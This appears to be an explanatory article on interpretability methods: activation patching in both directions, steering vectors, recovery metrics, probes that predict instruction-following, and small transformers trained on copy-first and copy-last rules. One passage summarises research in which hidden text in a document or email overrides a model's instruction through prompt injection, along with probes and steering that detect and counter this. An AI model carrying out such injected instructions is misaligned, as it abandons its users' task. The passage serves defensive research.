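# Testing whether activating a neural network's internal components reproduces rule-following behaviour

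## What the test asks and how it is run

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that measures and changes the numbers inside a neural network to study how it computes its outputs. Much of this research concerns rules that a network follows only for certain inputs. One example is a language model that completes "Bob works as a" with "builder" because its training sentences paired that name with that job. When the sentence begins with "Alice" instead, no rule applies, and the model gives "builder" about as often as any other job. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built rules of this kind into small networks in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*.

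Changing the name and reading the completions shows whether the model follows the rule, but finding which part of the network carries the rule requires intervening inside it. Recording every internal number during the Bob and Alice sentences and comparing them is not enough, because one changed word alters most of the computation after it. The comparison would turn up parts that only register the name and parts that deal with spelling or gender, along with the part that links Bob to building. To tell these apart, the researcher takes one part of the network, sets it during the Alice sentence to the state it had during the Bob sentence, and checks whether the model outputs "builder". If it does, that part in that state was enough to produce the behaviour on an input that did not call for it.

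### The parts of a transformer

The language models behind today's chat assistants are nearly all transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position a vector, a list of numbers that the network revises layer by layer. Each layer adds its own output to that vector:

*vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output*

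The vector after the last layer is the starting vector plus the sum of everything the layers added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this running sum, called the residual stream, as a shared channel that the network's components read from and write to. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can replace one with another.

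Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. Each head computes a query, a key and a value at every position. It compares the current position's query with the keys at earlier positions, and the closer the match, the more of the corresponding value it copies. In "Bob works as a", a head whose query at the final "a" matches the key at "Bob" brings information about the name to the position where the model has to predict a job. An MLP transforms the vector at each position separately and often supplies learned facts. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

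In this literature, a "component" is anything a researcher can measure and change separately, from a whole layer's output down to one attention head or one direction in the residual stream. A component's activation is the set of numbers it produces for a given input.

### Four steps

The test starts with pairs of inputs that differ only in the trigger, the part that calls for the rule. For example, "This person is named Bob and works as a" can be paired with the same sentence using "Alice", which serves as the neutral input. The inputs must match closely because the experiment can only detect what differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Exchanging activations with an Italian version of the sentence locates where the model represents the language of the text, while exchanging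 them with "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark. Both sentences in a pair should also have the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up.

The next step is to find candidate components. The direct method is to intervene on every component in turn and see which ones change the output. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the whole residual stream at each layer and position, then moving to single heads and MLPs, and only then to individual connections between them. Testing every connection this way requires a separate run of the network for each one. In large models, researchers often estimate all the effects at once from gradients, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Attention weights and linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property off the activations) can also suggest candidates, but they only show that information is present,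 and the network may not use it.

Networks do not always follow a rule when its trigger is present, so the third step compares the candidate components' activations when the network follows the rule and when it does not. A component that carries the Bob rule should activate differently in Bob sentences that end in "builder" than in Bob sentences that end in something else. If its activation is the same in both, the component may only detect the name.

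The researcher then activates the remaining candidates on neutral inputs. The intervention has to work across many sentences, because one completion is weak evidence. Barez and colleagues also recommend activating an equal number of randomly chosen components. If these produce "builder" nearly as often, the test has not shown that the candidates are special.

### Activation patching in both directions

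The standard way to carry out the intervention is activation patching. (The same technique, or a close variant, also goes by the names causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.) Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay it out as three forward passes, a forward pass being one run of the network from input to output:

1. Run the model on the clean input, where the behaviour occurs, and store the activations.
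2. Run it on the corrupted input, where the behaviour does not occur, and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value stored in the clean run. Everything after that component recomputes as usual.

For the Bob rule, the Bob sentence is the clean input and the Alice sentence is the corrupted input. In the best experiments, the "corrupted" input is an ordinary, undamaged sentence.

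Patching an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run is called denoising, and it tests whether the restored activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Patching the other way, from the Alice run into the Bob run, is called noising, and it tests whether the component's normal contribution is necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric and that neither result implies the other.

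Denoising is inherently biased towards late components, because their stored activations already contain the results of earlier work. In a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high score for "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head alone does not, even though the neuron depends on the head in every ordinary run. At the extreme, restoring the entire residual stream after the last layer at the final position yields "builder" every time, without showing where in the network the rule is located. A success is therefore more informative when the researcher restores less of the network and does so at an earlier layer.

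A claim that some heads "suffice" for a rule can also rest on a stricter test. Barez and colleagues call a circuit, meaning a set of components and the connections between them, sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour after the researcher fills everything outside it with activations from a corrupted run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that this test can disagree with the easier one because clean activations placed in a corrupted run can affect later components through connections outside the proposed circuit. The stricter test blocks those effects by corrupting everything outside the circuit.

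### Sufficient without being necessary, and the reverse

Heimersheim and Nanda use an example to show what each direction of patching misses. In it, two components, A and B, feed a third, C, which raises the score of "builder".

In the first version, C responds only when both A and B are active (A AND B). A signals that the name is Bob, and B signals that the sentence should be completed with a job. The corrupted input, "Alice lives in a", lacks both signals. In the second version, A and B are two heads that each copy the name Bob to the last position, and C responds when either is active (A OR B).

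| How A and B feed C | Restore only A in the corrupted run | Corrupt only A in the clean run | Status of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | no "builder" | "builder" disappears | necessary, not sufficient |
| A OR B | "builder" appears | "builder" stays | sufficient, not necessary |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third arrangement, the ADDER, in which each input adds its own share to the total, so patching in either direction shows an effect. Noising finds all the components in AND and ADDER arrangements, and denoising finds all those in OR and ADDER arrangements. A researcher can run both and compare the lists to tell which type of arrangement each component belongs to. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that, in the language models they examined, OR arrangements typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND arrangements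 often joined paths with different functions that the task needed together. A test that only activates components on neutral inputs will therefore be good at finding backup paths but poor at finding paths that the task needs together.

Backups are common enough to affect the results of necessity tests. The language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and when a researcher disables one of them, another head that had contributed little takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups replaced about 70% of a lost contribution. The remaining 30% is usually still detectable, but a necessity test then greatly understates how much the original head contributed.

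Bruijns and colleagues found that a component can be sufficient for following a rule without being necessary. They studied two-layer networks that copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on which rule the preceding examples illustrate. In networks that had seen mostly last-symbol examples early in training, they replaced the second layer's attention output with its average value. Accuracy on copying the last symbol stayed at 99.1%, so that attention block was not necessary. But when they used inputs whose examples pointed to the other rule and restored the block's keys and values from a clean run, accuracy rose from 2.8% to 98.4%, as high as in the clean run. Their explanation is that the first layer had already written the answer into the residual stream, where the second layer's MLP could read it without the attention block.

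The table also depends on the choice of corrupted input. If the same AND network is tested with "Alice works as a" as the corrupted input, a job should still come next, so B has the same activation in both runs. Restoring A alone now produces "builder", and A counts as sufficient. Restoring B changes nothing because its two activations are identical, so B does not show up in the results.

### Adding a vector instead

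Steering is the other common way to activate something on a neutral input. Where a patch overwrites a component's activation, steering leaves it in place and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a strength that the researcher chooses:

*steered activation = original activation + strength × steering vector*

A steering vector is often computed by averaging the activations over many inputs with the trigger and subtracting the average over many inputs without it. Patching is similar, because replacing the Alice activation with the Bob activation is the same as adding the difference between them at a strength of exactly one. But a patch uses the difference for a single pair of sentences, including everything peculiar to that pair, while the averaging behind a steering vector removes most such peculiarities.

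The average is an advantage for practical control, because the same vector works on any input and needs no matched partner. But it is weaker evidence in one respect. A patched activation is a state the network produced on some input, even if that state has never occurred with the rest of the Alice sentence. A steering vector at high strength can push the residual stream to values that no input would produce, and the resulting behaviour may be poor evidence of how the network normally works. Success at moderate strength is also limited evidence. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction which turns refusals on and off in a chat model need not be the only or complete way the model represents refusal.

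### Measuring how much comes back

Most patches produce part of the effect, so researchers report recovery, the share of the gap between the two unpatched runs that the patch closes:

*recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)*

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model gives the rule's answer on 98% of clean inputs and 4% of corrupted ones, and that a patch raises the rate on corrupted inputs to 70%. Recovery is (70 − 4) / (98 − 4) = 66 / 94, or about 0.70. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it closed the whole gap. Negative values mean the output moved away from the clean result, and values above 1 mean it went past it.

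The ratio has several names. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which uses multiple-choice questions, calls it faithfulness. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it a normalized recovery rate, runs every patch in both directions and reports the mean. Averaging gives a single number, but it can hide the asymmetry between sufficiency and necessity. A mean of 0.5 could mean an effect of 0.5 in each direction, or a complete effect in one direction and none in the other.

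The choice of metric in the formula also affects the result. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it changes only when the model's top answer does, so it can miss a component that raises the right answer from fifth place to second. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They prefer the logit difference, as do Zhang and Nanda. This is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. It can still mislead, because the wrong answer usually starts with a high logit on the corrupted input, so a patch that only damages the model will lower that logit and look like an improvement. Checking the two logits separately shows when this has happened.

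The worst distortions come from a poor choice of corrupted input. For example, if the network gives the rule's answer 98% of the time on the clean input and still gives it 90% of the time on the corrupted one, the gap is only 8 points, so a chance fluctuation of 4 points would count as a recovery of 0.5.

The other kind is harder to spot, because it comes from corrupting too much. Suppose the model's vocabulary has four jobs and the corrupted input is a string of nonsense, on which the probability of "builder" is practically zero. The researcher then restores a component that carries no rule, only the information that a job comes next. The model spreads its probability over the four jobs, so "builder" gets 0.25, and with a clean probability of 0.98 the recovery is about 0.26. If the corrupted input is instead "Alice works as a", the model already predicts a job and gives "builder" 0.25, so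 the same component scores 0. These figures are also invented, but the size of the effect is realistic. Zhang and Nanda corrupted factual sentences for the model GPT-2 XL in two ways, by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens and by swapping the subject for a similar one ("The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum"). When they restored groups of MLP layers, the highest effect under noise was two to five times the highest effect under swapping.

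Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that noise inflates the results, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping gave sharper peaks. But they found evidence in the John-and-Mary sentences that noise disrupts parts of the network it was not meant to affect. On clean sentences, the name-copying heads had an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name. After noise, their attention was split almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally guide them gave a recovery of 1.04 when the corruption was a swapped name and 0.49 when it was noise. Noise made the figure too low here, so the error can go in either direction. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping wherever the sentences allow it.

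Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit must perform depends on the ablation used to test it. For a conditional rule, the safest corrupted input changes only the condition. This narrow contrast hides every component that the original and corrupted inputs share, as it hid B, so a careful researcher repeats the experiment with other contrasts.

### Three things that "reproduces the behaviour" can mean

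High recovery doesn't show what a patch has restored. In the weakest sense, the patch restores the **output**, so that "Alice works as a" now ends in "builder". Recovery usually measures this, and a component could achieve it by carrying only the word "builder".

A patch reproduces the rule when the network applies the rule correctly to a new input and gives an answer that was not in the run the activation came from. The Bob rule is a poor test because its answer never varies. A rule such as "give the first letter of the word" is better. For example, the activation from a run in which the model correctly answers "t" for "tiger" can be patched into a run where the examples call for the last letter and the word is "camel". If the model still answers "l", the patch did not change the answer. If it answers "t", the component carried a finished answer. Only "c" shows that the component carried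 the instruction to take the first letter, which the rest of the network then applied to "camel".

The most demanding sense requires reproducing the rule's dependence on its **condition**. A conditional rule gives a particular answer when the condition holds and otherwise changes nothing. A researcher therefore has to find the network's internal signal for the condition and show that changing it can turn the behaviour on and off. Writing the signal for "Bob" into the Alice sentence should produce "builder", and writing the signal for "Alice" into the Bob sentence should remove it. Completions that the rule does not govern should not change. A steering vector that raises the score of "builder" everywhere fails this test, because it also makes "Alice lives in a" more likely to end in "builder". To measure such side effects, Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score, which is an intervention's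 effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours.

Activating a component on neutral inputs can establish the first of these results and, with a well-chosen rule, the second. It cannot by itself establish dependence on the condition, because the researcher has directly produced the state that the condition would normally cause.

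## Comparing runs that follow the rule with runs that fail

Researchers can find components to try patching by comparing runs that follow a rule with runs where the trigger is present but the network doesn't follow the rule. This is easy because it requires no intervention in the network, but the results are only as reliable as the sorting of runs into the two groups.

### Scoring the runs

Runs that follow a rule are easiest to separate from runs that fail when a program can check the rule. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 541 prompts covering 25 types of rule that code can check, such as "no commas" or "write exactly 100 words". *The Compliance Gap* (2026) explains that a word counter can check whether a text is under 400 words without human judgment, but that such checks only work when the output shows whether the rule was followed. If a model is told to read each file individually,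 the text it produces doesn't show whether it did.

Program checks can also be misleading. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) identifies several IFEval cases with attainability problems, so a failure on one of them is weak evidence about the model. Useless outputs can also pass. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues describe an intervention that turned 98.3% of a chat model's outputs into repetition loops, yet the checker still scored 27.6% of the outputs as compliant. They therefore counted only outputs that passed a separate quality check.

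When the answer is a single token, the logit difference gives a finer score than pass or fail. In the John-and-Mary sentences, runs with logit differences of +0.1 and +6 both favour the right name, but the first nearly failed. Grouping them together makes it harder to find what separates success from failure. A researcher can avoid this by relating the activations directly to the logit difference.

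A model may break a rule because it lacks the skill to follow it. For example, a model that replies in plain prose when asked for JSON, a structured data format, may be unable to write valid JSON. Comparing its failures with another model's successes would then identify the missing skill and reveal little about rule-following. To address this, Balp-Straffon and colleagues first tested every instruction on its own. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions (such as JSON or prose, past or present tense), and all eight of their models complied at least 94% of the time when given only one of the two. They then put one instruction in the system message, where a developer sets the rules, and the opposite one in the user's message. The share of answers that obeyed the system message ranged from 10% to 96% across the models. Since ability barely varied, this spread reflects which instruction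 each model followed.

Ideally the prompt would stay the same too. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran the Qwen3 models on IFEval twice, once with their built-in written reasoning on and once with it off. The average pass rate was less than four percentage points lower with reasoning on, but between 10% and 20% of the prompts changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. The model clearly has the ability to pass those prompts, and the wording of the task cannot explain the difference. Most comparisons take their successes and failures from different prompts, so any difference between the prompts can look like a sign of success.

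### Predicting the outcome before the answer begins

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, tested whether a chat model's activations before it starts writing predict whether its answer will follow the instruction. They combined each of five instruction types from IFEval with the same 100 tasks, so that differences between instruction types could not come from the tasks. Four chat models answered the prompts, and a program marked each answer as a success or a failure. Heo and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict that mark from the activations.

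The results are reported as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose three successes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failures score 0.6 and 0.2. The success scores higher in five of the six possible success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Unlike accuracy, AUROC can't be raised by always guessing the more common outcome. If a model succeeds 80% of the time, a probe that always predicts "success" has 80% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5.

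On tasks that were not in the training data, the probes reached an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88, depending on the model. These figures come from an early layer at the first token, when the model had processed the prompt but not yet begun to answer. On instruction types that were not in the training data, the probes were close to chance, so they had not detected a general sign that the model would follow an instruction.

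Heo and colleagues also tried to improve the models' behaviour by shifting the activations along the probe's direction while the model processed the prompt. In Llama-2-13B this raised the success rate from 61% to 65%, while a shift in a random direction lowered it to 54%. The gain over the unmodified model is four points, smaller than the 11-point gap between the two shifts. With five instruction types and 100 tasks, or 500 prompts, four points would be about 20 answers. The researchers also tested the shift on the same data they had used to train the probe, which favours a good result.

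The prompt contained the instruction throughout, so the experiment tested whether the shift helps a model obey a rule it has already been given. It did not test whether the direction can produce the behaviour on a neutral input, so it is not a sufficiency test in the sense used for patching.

In a further experiment, Heo and colleagues altered prompts in several ways and found that the direction tracked a prompt's phrasing more closely than the difficulty of the task or the instruction, so the direction may represent phrasing. The experiment used only 20 prompts and two Llama models, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the weak transfer between instruction types. If some wordings work better than others for a particular instruction, a probe can predict success by detecting the wording, and it will then be of little use for a different instruction.

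### One signal or many

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, looked for a signal shared by all instructions and concluded that there is no universal mechanism. They tested three chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on nine tasks, ranging from exact character counts and JSON to sentiment and formality. They trained a specialist probe for each task to distinguish texts that met the request from texts that did not, and a general probe on all nine tasks together. If the models had a single signal that a text satisfies its instruction, the general probe should have performed as well as the specialist probes.

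The general probe usually did worse than the specialist probes, though not by much. In Llama 3.1 8B, the general probe averaged 72% accuracy, and the specialists averaged between 69% for topic and 82% for character count. These averages cover every layer and position, including many where no probe did well. The general probe also fell short of the specialists' best accuracy in all three models. The signals for counts, excluded words and JSON were readable in the first layers, while those for topic, sentiment and formality were clearest in later ones.

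Probes mostly transferred poorly between tasks, with some exceptions, such as Llama's topic probe, which was right 78% to 87% of the time on sentiment and excluded words. Rocchetti and Ferrara also erased the directions one probe relied on from the activations and measured how far another probe's accuracy fell. Erasing the general probe's directions hardly affected most specialist probes. Rocchetti and Ferrara call this a causal ablation, but the models generated no text during it, so it shows an effect on probes and cannot establish which directions the models use to follow an instruction.

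Some probes were not specific to instructions. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the signals for character count and JSON were often stronger in open-ended text with no instruction than in text written to follow one. Those probes had probably learned general features of text. In Llama, the signals for most tasks stayed close to zero when there was no instruction.

The results seem to contradict Heo and colleagues on one point. Rocchetti and Ferrara found that their probes were about 50% accurate until the answer began, then rose to between 85% and 95% as the model wrote it, peaking at the final token. They infer that models check whether they are meeting a constraint as they write and do little planning beforehand.

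The way they built their data offers a simpler explanation. They ran the models on answers collected beforehand, instead of marking each model's own answers, and made the failures by swapping answers between prompts. A correct 20-word sentence, for example, became the failed answer to a request for five words. A transformer's activations at a given position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so before the answer begins they are the same whether the right or wrong sentence follows. With equal numbers of successes and failures, a probe at that point has almost nothing to predict from and would score about 50% even if the model planned every answer in detail.

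Heo and colleagues predicted how the models' own answers would turn out, so their result holds. The later rise in Rocchetti and Ferrara's data shows that a model's activations reflect whether the text so far matches the request, but not whether the model uses this information to correct itself. Rocchetti and Ferrara's case against a universal signal is stronger, because it concerns the answers themselves and because Heo and colleagues found similarly poor transfer with a different method.

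### Which of two instructions the model carries out

Transfer looks better when the outcome is always a choice between the same two options. In a prompt injection attack, text hidden in a document or email is meant to replace the model's original instruction. *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* reports that probes can detect from a model's activations whether it is carrying out the original task or the injected one. The signal appeared in several models and held up across attack wordings, injected tasks and established benchmarks. A steering vector derived from this signal made the models follow the original instruction more often.

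This is consistent with the evidence against a universal signal, because a probe for instruction overwrites only has to detect which of two competing instructions the model is following. That could look similar in many prompts even if the network handles counting words and writing politely in completely different ways.

High accuracy on such a choice still has to be compared with a suitable baseline. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on their conflicts between system and user instructions, the best one predicted the winner in Llama-3.1-8B with 97% accuracy from the last token of the prompt. The two outcomes were equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. But a classifier without access to the activations was right 80% of the time, using only which two instructions conflicted, how each was worded and which was in the system message. It could do this because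 some instructions nearly always win. The activations therefore added 17 percentage points over this baseline, compared with 47 over guessing. In two other models, they added 20 and 16 points over the baseline.

The same caution applies to Heo and colleagues' figures. An AUROC of 0.88 shows that the activations predict success, but some of that predictive power may come from properties of the prompt that a researcher could have identified by reading it.

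### A feature that marks failure

A researcher can check which of a network's individual features are more active in failed runs, instead of training a probe on everything at once. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, did this for GPT-2 Small on 300 sentences of the John-and-Mary kind. The model gave the right name in 239 of them, or 79.7%.

The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the residual stream as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. The list for this layer had 24,576 features, and 146 of them differed between successful and failed runs after correction for multiple comparisons. The strongest had an average activation of 10.28 in failed runs and 0.18 in successful ones. A public catalogue of these features lists it as relating to encryption and security keys.

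None of the 300 sentences was about encryption, but in 45 of them the object being handed over was "the keys". GPT-2 Small failed on 42 of those 45 and on 19 of the other 255. This pattern suggests but does not establish that the word "keys" activates an encryption feature, which then disrupts the search for the right name.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested whether the feature caused the failures by removing its contribution at every position in the 45 sentences. If it did, accuracy should have recovered, but the number of correct answers fell from three to two. They then trained a classifier to predict failure from the raw residual stream, without the autoencoder. It reached an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.927 for the hundred strongest features combined and 0.839 for the encryption feature alone. The features made the signal easier to name but did not improve the prediction. They also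 generated five different sets of 300 sentences. The model failed on 75% to 93% of the "keys" sentences in each set, but the encryption feature ranked first in only one.

They describe the feature as a correlate of failure and not "a sufficient cause", but removing it tests whether it is necessary for the failure. They did not test sufficiency, which would mean activating the feature in sentences about a book or a ball and seeing whether the model starts to fail. Several other features had almost the same difference between failed and successful runs, so if they carry the same information, removing one would leave the others in place. The damage could also happen in an earlier layer. The ablation rules out the simplest explanation, that this one feature at this layer is responsible.

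It is also unclear how much the comparison revealed about failure in general. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi excluded the "keys" sentences, the number of features that reliably separated failures from successes fell from 146 to five, so most of the original features reflected problems with that one word.

### When failed answers attend more to the rule

Two results seem to conflict on whether a model breaks a rule because it gives the rule too little attention.

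Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, found that models attend more to the constraint in failed answers than in successful ones. They took problems that a model had already solved and asked it to solve them again, with properties of its own correct solution added as explicit constraints, such as its length, its method or some of its words. Performance dropped, even though the model's earlier solution had met every constraint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 96.7% of its successes in mathematics and 85.0% on questions that require combining several facts, and many weaker models lost much more.

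To measure attention to the constraint, Qi and colleagues took the smallest set of tokens that together received half of a head's attention, and calculated what share of them belonged to the constraint. They divided this by the constraint's share of the whole context. If the constraint makes up 10% of the context but 20% of that set, the score is 2. In seven models working on mathematics, failed answers had higher scores than successful ones at most steps, and the gap widened towards the end.

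Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, increased the attention to instructions on purpose, and compliance improved. Before an attention head turns its scores into weights, their method adds a constant *B* to the score of every instruction token, in every head and layer. The weights depend exponentially on the scores, so this multiplies the instruction's weight by *M* = e^*B* before the head rescales everything to add up to 1. If the instruction's share of the attention was *p*, its new share is

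*new share = M·p / (M·p + 1 − p)*

In Llama 3 8B, boosting raised the success rate on tasks where the model had to adopt a persona from 86.0% with the instruction alone to 92.5%. On tasks where it had to express an emotion, the rate rose from 69.3% to 88.0%. Boosting did not improve accuracy on question answering, which stayed at 62.5%, or the score for avoiding toxic text, which went from 64% to 62%, well within the margin of error.

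Guardieiro and colleagues count an answer as a failure if it does not follow the instruction, whereas Qi and colleagues count it as a failure if it solves the mathematics problem incorrectly, whether or not it meets the constraints. In a separate test by Qi and colleagues, where the constraints were required keywords, the models satisfied the constraints more than 94% of the time on average but kept only 84% of their correct solutions. Many of the failed answers must therefore have obeyed the rule, so extra attention to the rule could have helped the models comply while taking attention away from the problem.

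The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose an instruction starts with 10% of a head's attention. With *M* = 3, its share rises to 25%. With *M* = 19, near the top of the range that Guardieiro and colleagues tried, it takes about 68% and leaves 32% for everything else, including the user's question. They predict from theory that beyond some point the model will lose information it needs for the task. They saw this with a rival method, which forces the instruction's share above a fixed minimum. At a high setting, a model told to sound sad and asked how it defines art described its sadness and never discussed art. A model can still sound sad when a good deal of extra attention goes to the instruction, but it probably can't do a long calculation that way.

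Boosting changes the attention but not the prompt, so the change in compliance is an effect of the boost. Qi and colleagues only recorded attention. They favour the explanation that constraints distract the model, but their result is equally compatible with the reverse, in which a model that has already gone wrong in the calculation attends more to the constraints because it has little else to use. The widening gap near the end of failed answers fits either explanation.

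Senthil Kumar's data come closer to a direct test because they measure compliance itself. For rules about exact form, such as avoiding commas, the written reasoning behind failed answers was slightly more relevant to the rule than the reasoning behind successful ones. The correlation between relevance and compliance was only about −0.05, and a different measure of relevance gave +0.21. Models do fail such rules after reasoning about them at length, but these results don't justify concluding that the reasoning causes the failures.

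### Signals that accompany success without causing it

A component's activity may differ between successful and failed runs for several reasons. The component may cause the success, or it may only respond to something in the prompt that makes success likely, as the encryption feature responded to the word "keys". It may also respond to a success or failure that another part of the network has already determined. In any of these cases, a probe of the component can predict very accurately whether a run succeeds.

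Balp-Straffon and colleagues show that a direction can predict a model's behaviour well without controlling it. They used three standard methods to find a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that separates runs in which the model followed the system message from runs in which it followed the user instead. All three methods separated the runs well, but the directions had little in common. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.02 and 0.30, depending on the pair. When two groups of runs differ in many respects, many directions will separate them, so good separation does not show which direction the network uses.

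They then steered the model with several of these directions on four of the conflicts, where it normally obeyed the system message 13.2% of the time. The direction that separated the runs best raised this to only 15.6%. An average of four probe directions, one for each conflict, raised it to 53.0%, so ranking the directions by how well they predict the outcome would have picked a less effective one for steering.

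Even when steering increases compliance, the experiment needs a random direction as a control. *Who is In Charge?*, which also studies conflicts between system and user instructions, reports that steering strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed to favour, and that random directions also increased compliance. In Heo and colleagues' experiment, a random direction reduced compliance. The effect of a random direction evidently varies with the set-up, so each experiment needs to measure it.

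These comparisons can also miss signals that causally affect the output, as probes do in some models with planted triggers. A more basic problem is that both groups of runs contain the trigger, so a component that responds to it the same way every time will show no difference between success and failure, even if the network could never follow the rule without it.

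## Small networks trained on known rules

Researchers don't know for certain which rule a pretrained model has learned or which details of a prompt affect it. They can avoid much of this uncertainty by inventing the rules, generating the training data and training a small network on it. They can also build pairs of inputs that differ only in the trigger. Bruijns and colleagues did this with two tasks. They also varied the order of the training material and found that this affected where in the network the rules ended up.

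### Copying the first or the last symbol

In the simpler task, the network reads four labelled strings and has to label a fifth. Each string has five symbols from a vocabulary of 50. The correct label is the string's first symbol under the copy-first rule and its last symbol under copy-last. The input doesn't name the rule, so the network must infer it from the examples. Given "jaegm" as the fifth string, it should answer "j" after copy-first examples and "m" after copy-last ones.

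The networks were two-layer transformers trained for 120 passes over the same 20,000 sequences. In balanced training, half of the sequences followed each rule throughout. In imbalanced training, 90% followed copy-last at the start, and that share fell gradually to half. All 100 imbalanced runs learned to apply both rules to new sequences, but only 22 of 100 balanced runs did. The balanced networks that failed had memorised their training sequences, and on new ones they kept splitting their probability between the first and last symbols. Balanced training still failed when Bruijns and colleagues generated fresh sequences for every pass. None of the 20 balanced runs succeeded, compared with 19 of 20 imbalanced runs.

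The internal analysis covered only networks that had learned both rules, so its results for balanced training describe a minority of the balanced runs. In imbalanced networks, averaging out second-layer attention cut accuracy on copy-first to 2.06% but hardly affected copy-last. In balanced networks, the same ablation damaged performance on both rules. This suggests that both rules share one pathway after balanced training, while copy-last has a separate pathway after imbalanced training.

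Direct logit attribution offers another view of the same question without changing anything in the network. It uses the fact that the final vector is a sum of everything the components added to the residual stream. The network computes a token's logit from that vector in two steps: it rescales the vector, then takes its dot product with a learned vector for the token. If the researcher holds the rescaling fixed at its value in the actual run, the logit also splits into a sum, with one term per component:

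*component's contribution to a token's logit = (component's output / σ) · (γ × token's vector)*

Here σ is the spread of the numbers in the final vector, and γ is a learned scale for each dimension. For example, if a hypothetical logit of 9 breaks down into 7 from the second MLP, 1.5 from second-layer attention and 0.5 from everything else, most of the logit comes directly from that MLP. The method counts only direct contributions, so a first-layer head could score zero even if it supplies all the information the MLP uses. In the copying networks, the attributions agreed with the ablations.

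### Restoring the rule after swapping the examples

For activation patching, Bruijns and colleagues swapped the labels of the four examples to those of the other rule and left every string unchanged, including the fifth. The networks then followed the other rule and gave the original answer less than 4% of the time on average. The researchers restored one part of the second layer at a time from the clean run and calculated the recovery:

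| Restored in the second layer | Imbalanced, copy-first | Imbalanced, copy-last | Balanced, copy-first | Balanced, copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention queries | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attention keys | 81.2% | 39.0% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Attention values | 19.7% | 19.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Keys and values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Input to the MLP | 54.9% | 89.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The result for the keys in balanced networks is unusually informative because keys affect only where a head looks. When only the keys come from the clean run, the copied symbol still comes from the corrupted run's own values, so the restored keys can't have carried a finished answer such as "j". They must have brought back the choice of position, and the head copied the symbol at that position. This is close to reproducing the rule itself, although a patch between runs with different fifth strings would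 confirm it more directly.

The MLP's input is harder to interpret because it includes the output of second-layer attention. Restoring this input could therefore bring back an answer from either layer. For copy-last in imbalanced networks, only the ablation indicates that the first layer can supply the answer alone.

Recovery also varied widely between networks. Among imbalanced runs, the standard deviation was 34 percentage points for recovery from the keys on copy-last and 37 for recovery from the MLP's input on copy-first. Some of these networks must have distributed the computation across their components quite differently from others, despite having the same architecture and training schedule, so a circuit found in one trained network may differ from the circuit in another.

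### Making the network refuse

Bruijns and colleagues next trained the networks to refuse one of the rules. They added a refusal token to the vocabulary and fine-tuned the networks on sequences from both rules. 90% of the sequences followed the rule to be refused, with the refusal token as the correct answer. The other 10% followed the other rule and kept their normal answers. Balanced networks temporarily refused both rules, while imbalanced networks mostly refused only the intended one.

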